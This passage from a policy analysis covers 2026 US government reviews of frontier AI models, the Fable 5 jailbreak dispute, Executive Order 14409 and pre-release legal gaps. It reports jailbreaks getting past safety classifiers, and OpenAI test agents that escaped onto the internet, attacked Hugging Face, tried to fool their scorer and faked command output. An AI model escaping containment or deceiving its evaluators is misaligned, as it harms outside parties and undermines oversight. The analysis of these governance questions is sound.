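Anthropic replied that the technique gave attackers nothing new. It repeated the tasks on other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much weaker than Fable 5.

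Anthropic also argued that its safeguards were designed to tolerate small failures like this. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so someone who gets slightly past them may reach only routine security work. Anthropic puts the Amazon technique in this category. A more serious jailbreak would unlock one harmful ability, and the worst kind, a universal jailbreak, would unlock a range of them. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 by the end of June, though Anthropic thinks people will probably find one eventually.

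This is a strong reply if the test results are right, but outsiders could check very little of it at the time. Most of what has been reported about the government's reasoning comes from Anthropic. A researcher with the Amazon prompts could have tried them on GPT-5.5 or Kimi, but not on Fable 5, which was offline.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the original safeguards and the improved ones. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both extraordinarily strong, but it wrote this summary of their view while trying to reassure customers and keep the government's goodwill. If the summary is accurate, the order is hard to justify, because the department's own testers found even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong.

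Outside commentators mostly argued about motives. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, wrote on X that he couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The company had been in a public dispute with the administration since February. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, blamed Anthropic for describing its product as a weapon, since "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn). If he is right, other developers now have a reason to say less about what their models can do.

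Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts ordinary programming more often by blocking harmless requests. Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request, the change does little to prevent this technique.

The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has started drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily people can find out about it. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon technique would score very low for going beyond existing tools. It might score high for ease of use, because it needed little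 more than an ordinary request. The draft sets no score at which a company should withdraw a model, so it would not have settled whether Fable 5 should stay online.

Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but it wanted Congress to create that power by law, with a transparent process based on technical facts.

### What Executive Order 14409 covers

On June 2, ten days before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary system for reviewing what it calls covered frontier models.

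The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. The decision depends on a model's hacking abilities, which the government measures with a classified set of tests. A model that could help somebody make a biological weapon would not be covered if it was poor at hacking.

Developers choose whether to start the process. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered. It can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which it selects together with the government. This partner stage is meant to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order also directs officials to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

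The text places the 30 days before the partner stage, though press reports often describe them as coming before public release. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to partners for 13 days. If a developer did the same after giving the government the full 30 days, the public would get the model 43 days after the government did.

The order gives officials no power to block a release because of what they find. It states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In July a White House official cited this clause as barring any mandatory federal licensing, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

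The clause only prevents officials from using this section of the order as the basis for a licensing system. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including export control. The Commerce Department could therefore require a licence for foreigners to use Fable 5 ten days after the president signed the order.

### A request to OpenAI

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who said officials intervened because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos.

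OpenAI began the GPT-5.6 preview on June 26 with about 20 companies. It had been showing the model to officials for about a month and knew it might have to release it in steps. But it had not expected to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. Quartz (2026) reports that partners could use the model through Amazon's Bedrock service, among other routes.

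OpenAI complied but objected publicly. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. The company accepted the limit for now as the best way to reach a wide release within weeks. It also judged that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, fell short of the most dangerous level in the company's safety policy. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

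CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (Tarre, 2026) reported that OpenAI made all three models generally available in ChatGPT, Codex and the API on July 9. The limited preview had lasted 13 days.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI needed permission. A source told Axios that the administration had given it to the company. The White House official denied this and said that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI also described the arrangement as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). The official may be legally correct, but OpenAI agreed to the limit only two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, so it had good reason to think that a refusal could lead to an order.

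A request before launch disrupts people less than a recall, because nobody depends on the model yet. It also leaves less to challenge. Anthropic received a legal order that it could have contested in court, but a company that agrees to a request has no such order and may never learn what standard its model had to meet.

The review also did not address the danger OpenAI's models were creating that same week. On July 8, the day before the launch, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got back onto the internet. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face three days later ran on GPT-5.6 Sol without the public version's safeguards. Testing those safeguards could not have revealed that OpenAI's own test network was open.

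### Reviews since August

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The officials presented it to a group of companies on August 4 but did not let anyone scan or photograph it. The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Most public information about it comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

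Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but that it does not clearly define either term. It excludes open-weight models. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, record who used it, and limit its own employees' access.

The limit on employees is unusual because most proposals for regulating AI pay little attention to internal use, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. However, it would come late, because officials asked companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, and staff may have been using them for some time by then. Anthropic's employees, for example, had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it. A model that a company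 never plans to release might not be reviewed at all.

Leaving out open-weight models creates another gap, because their developers cannot withdraw them after release. Some companies also worry that customers will prefer closed models because the government has reviewed them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that the framework as a whole amounts to a licensing system run behind closed doors. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, objected that a rulebook known only to technology companies cannot protect the public.

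GPT-6 Astra was the first major test after the framework was finished. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in the model. It slowed development, as its own safety policy required, and voluntarily told the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September 1, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that the model did reach the critical level, and it released Astra on September 3.

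Sam Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra first. He said the process was voluntary, "But we of course did it" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). None of the seven main safety points in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, mentions the government. The two accounts don't specify how long officials had the model, what they tested or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. The clearest cause of the August delay was the company's own policy.

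Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 at about the same time, but only to a set of US organisations. According to tbreak, it was coordinating with the US government on giving access to more partners in the US and abroad. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic had declined to let the UK's AISI test the model before release, which concerned British officials. AISI, which had worked with Anthropic before, often publishes its findings, whereas the American tests are classified, so the public learns less when American tests replace AISI's.

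On September 29, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord focuses on independent audits and strong controls inside each company (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Audits could cover models that are never released, which the pre-release reviews would miss. But the commitments are only "morally binding", so a company that broke them would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

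### Which laws apply before release

The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was never for sale. Whether any law required OpenAI to report the model's actions depends on which events trigger that law's reporting requirement. The table compares the main rules, based on the two AI laws as originally enacted.

| Rule | What triggers it | Would it cover an unreleased model that causes harm during a test? |
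|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Placing a model on the European market | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | Training a very large model, with some duties starting only at release | Yes, but it requires a report only for certain kinds of harm |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer's choice to take part | Only if the developer had submitted the model |
| US export controls | Giving foreigners access to controlled technology | Only if the government had restricted the model |
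| US computer-crime law | Breaking into a computer without permission | Yes, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent |

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to a general-purpose model once a company supplies it in Europe, even for free. Developers of the most powerful models must then assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to regulators. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market.

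That exemption does not extend to testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial outside a laboratory to gather data on how well a system does its intended job. A regulator would have difficulty applying this definition to an agent that escaped and attacked a real company, because OpenAI had meant to keep its test sealed.

Some of the agents, however, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general release two days before the break-in. OpenAI's duties for that model had therefore probably begun, even though the company was using it in an internal test. A regulator would still have to decide whether the break-in was a serious incident, which the Act defines to include deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Stealing secrets from a company's servers does not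 clearly fit any of these, although taking personal data might fit the last.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies much earlier, once a developer has started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. If the developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally, and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those internal risks. A separate report on each new model isn't due until the developer releases that model.

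SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, even if the model is not on sale. But few events qualify. The definition covers deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or by loss of control over a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

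The remaining category is closest to what happened at OpenAI. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to fool the scorer, and some replaced the output of their commands with false text. ExploitGym was designed to test hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. But it is debatable whether cheating on a benchmark shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that existing state laws do not cover what happened at Hugging Face.

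California's law therefore applies to the unreleased model but probably does not cover the harm it did. The European law covers more kinds of harm, though probably only from models that have been released.

Older laws can apply whether or not a model has been released. The June order barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shows that export controls can restrict a model's use inside the company that built it. But these controls depend on nationality, so an American employee could have continued a dangerous test. Executive Order 14409 also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The main American law on such break-ins generally applies to intentional access, and OpenAI had not intended its agents to attack anyone.

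The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July, would require companies to maintain the ability to shut down, slow or suspend their models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu). Anthropic has already shown it can do this with a product in seven hours or less. The bill would make more difference if it also applied to research systems, since OpenAI took hours just to begin stopping its tests in July. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would instead put oversight of frontier models under a civilian-led framework. She argued that AI governance should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan).

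If a law applies only once a model is released, companies have a reason to keep risky models internal, where they can still speed up the company's research and can still escape during a test. Applying the law from the start of training covers these internal models too, but developers must then do paperwork for many models that never cause trouble.

Incident reporting could avoid both problems because the harm itself would trigger it. The law could require developers to report, within a fixed time, any case in which their model enters someone else's computer without permission. That would have covered the break-ins by OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models in 2026, whether or not the models were on sale. The White House framework includes no process for reporting such incidents publicly, and as of September Congress had not passed a law defining an incident or specifying who should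 investigate one (Axios).
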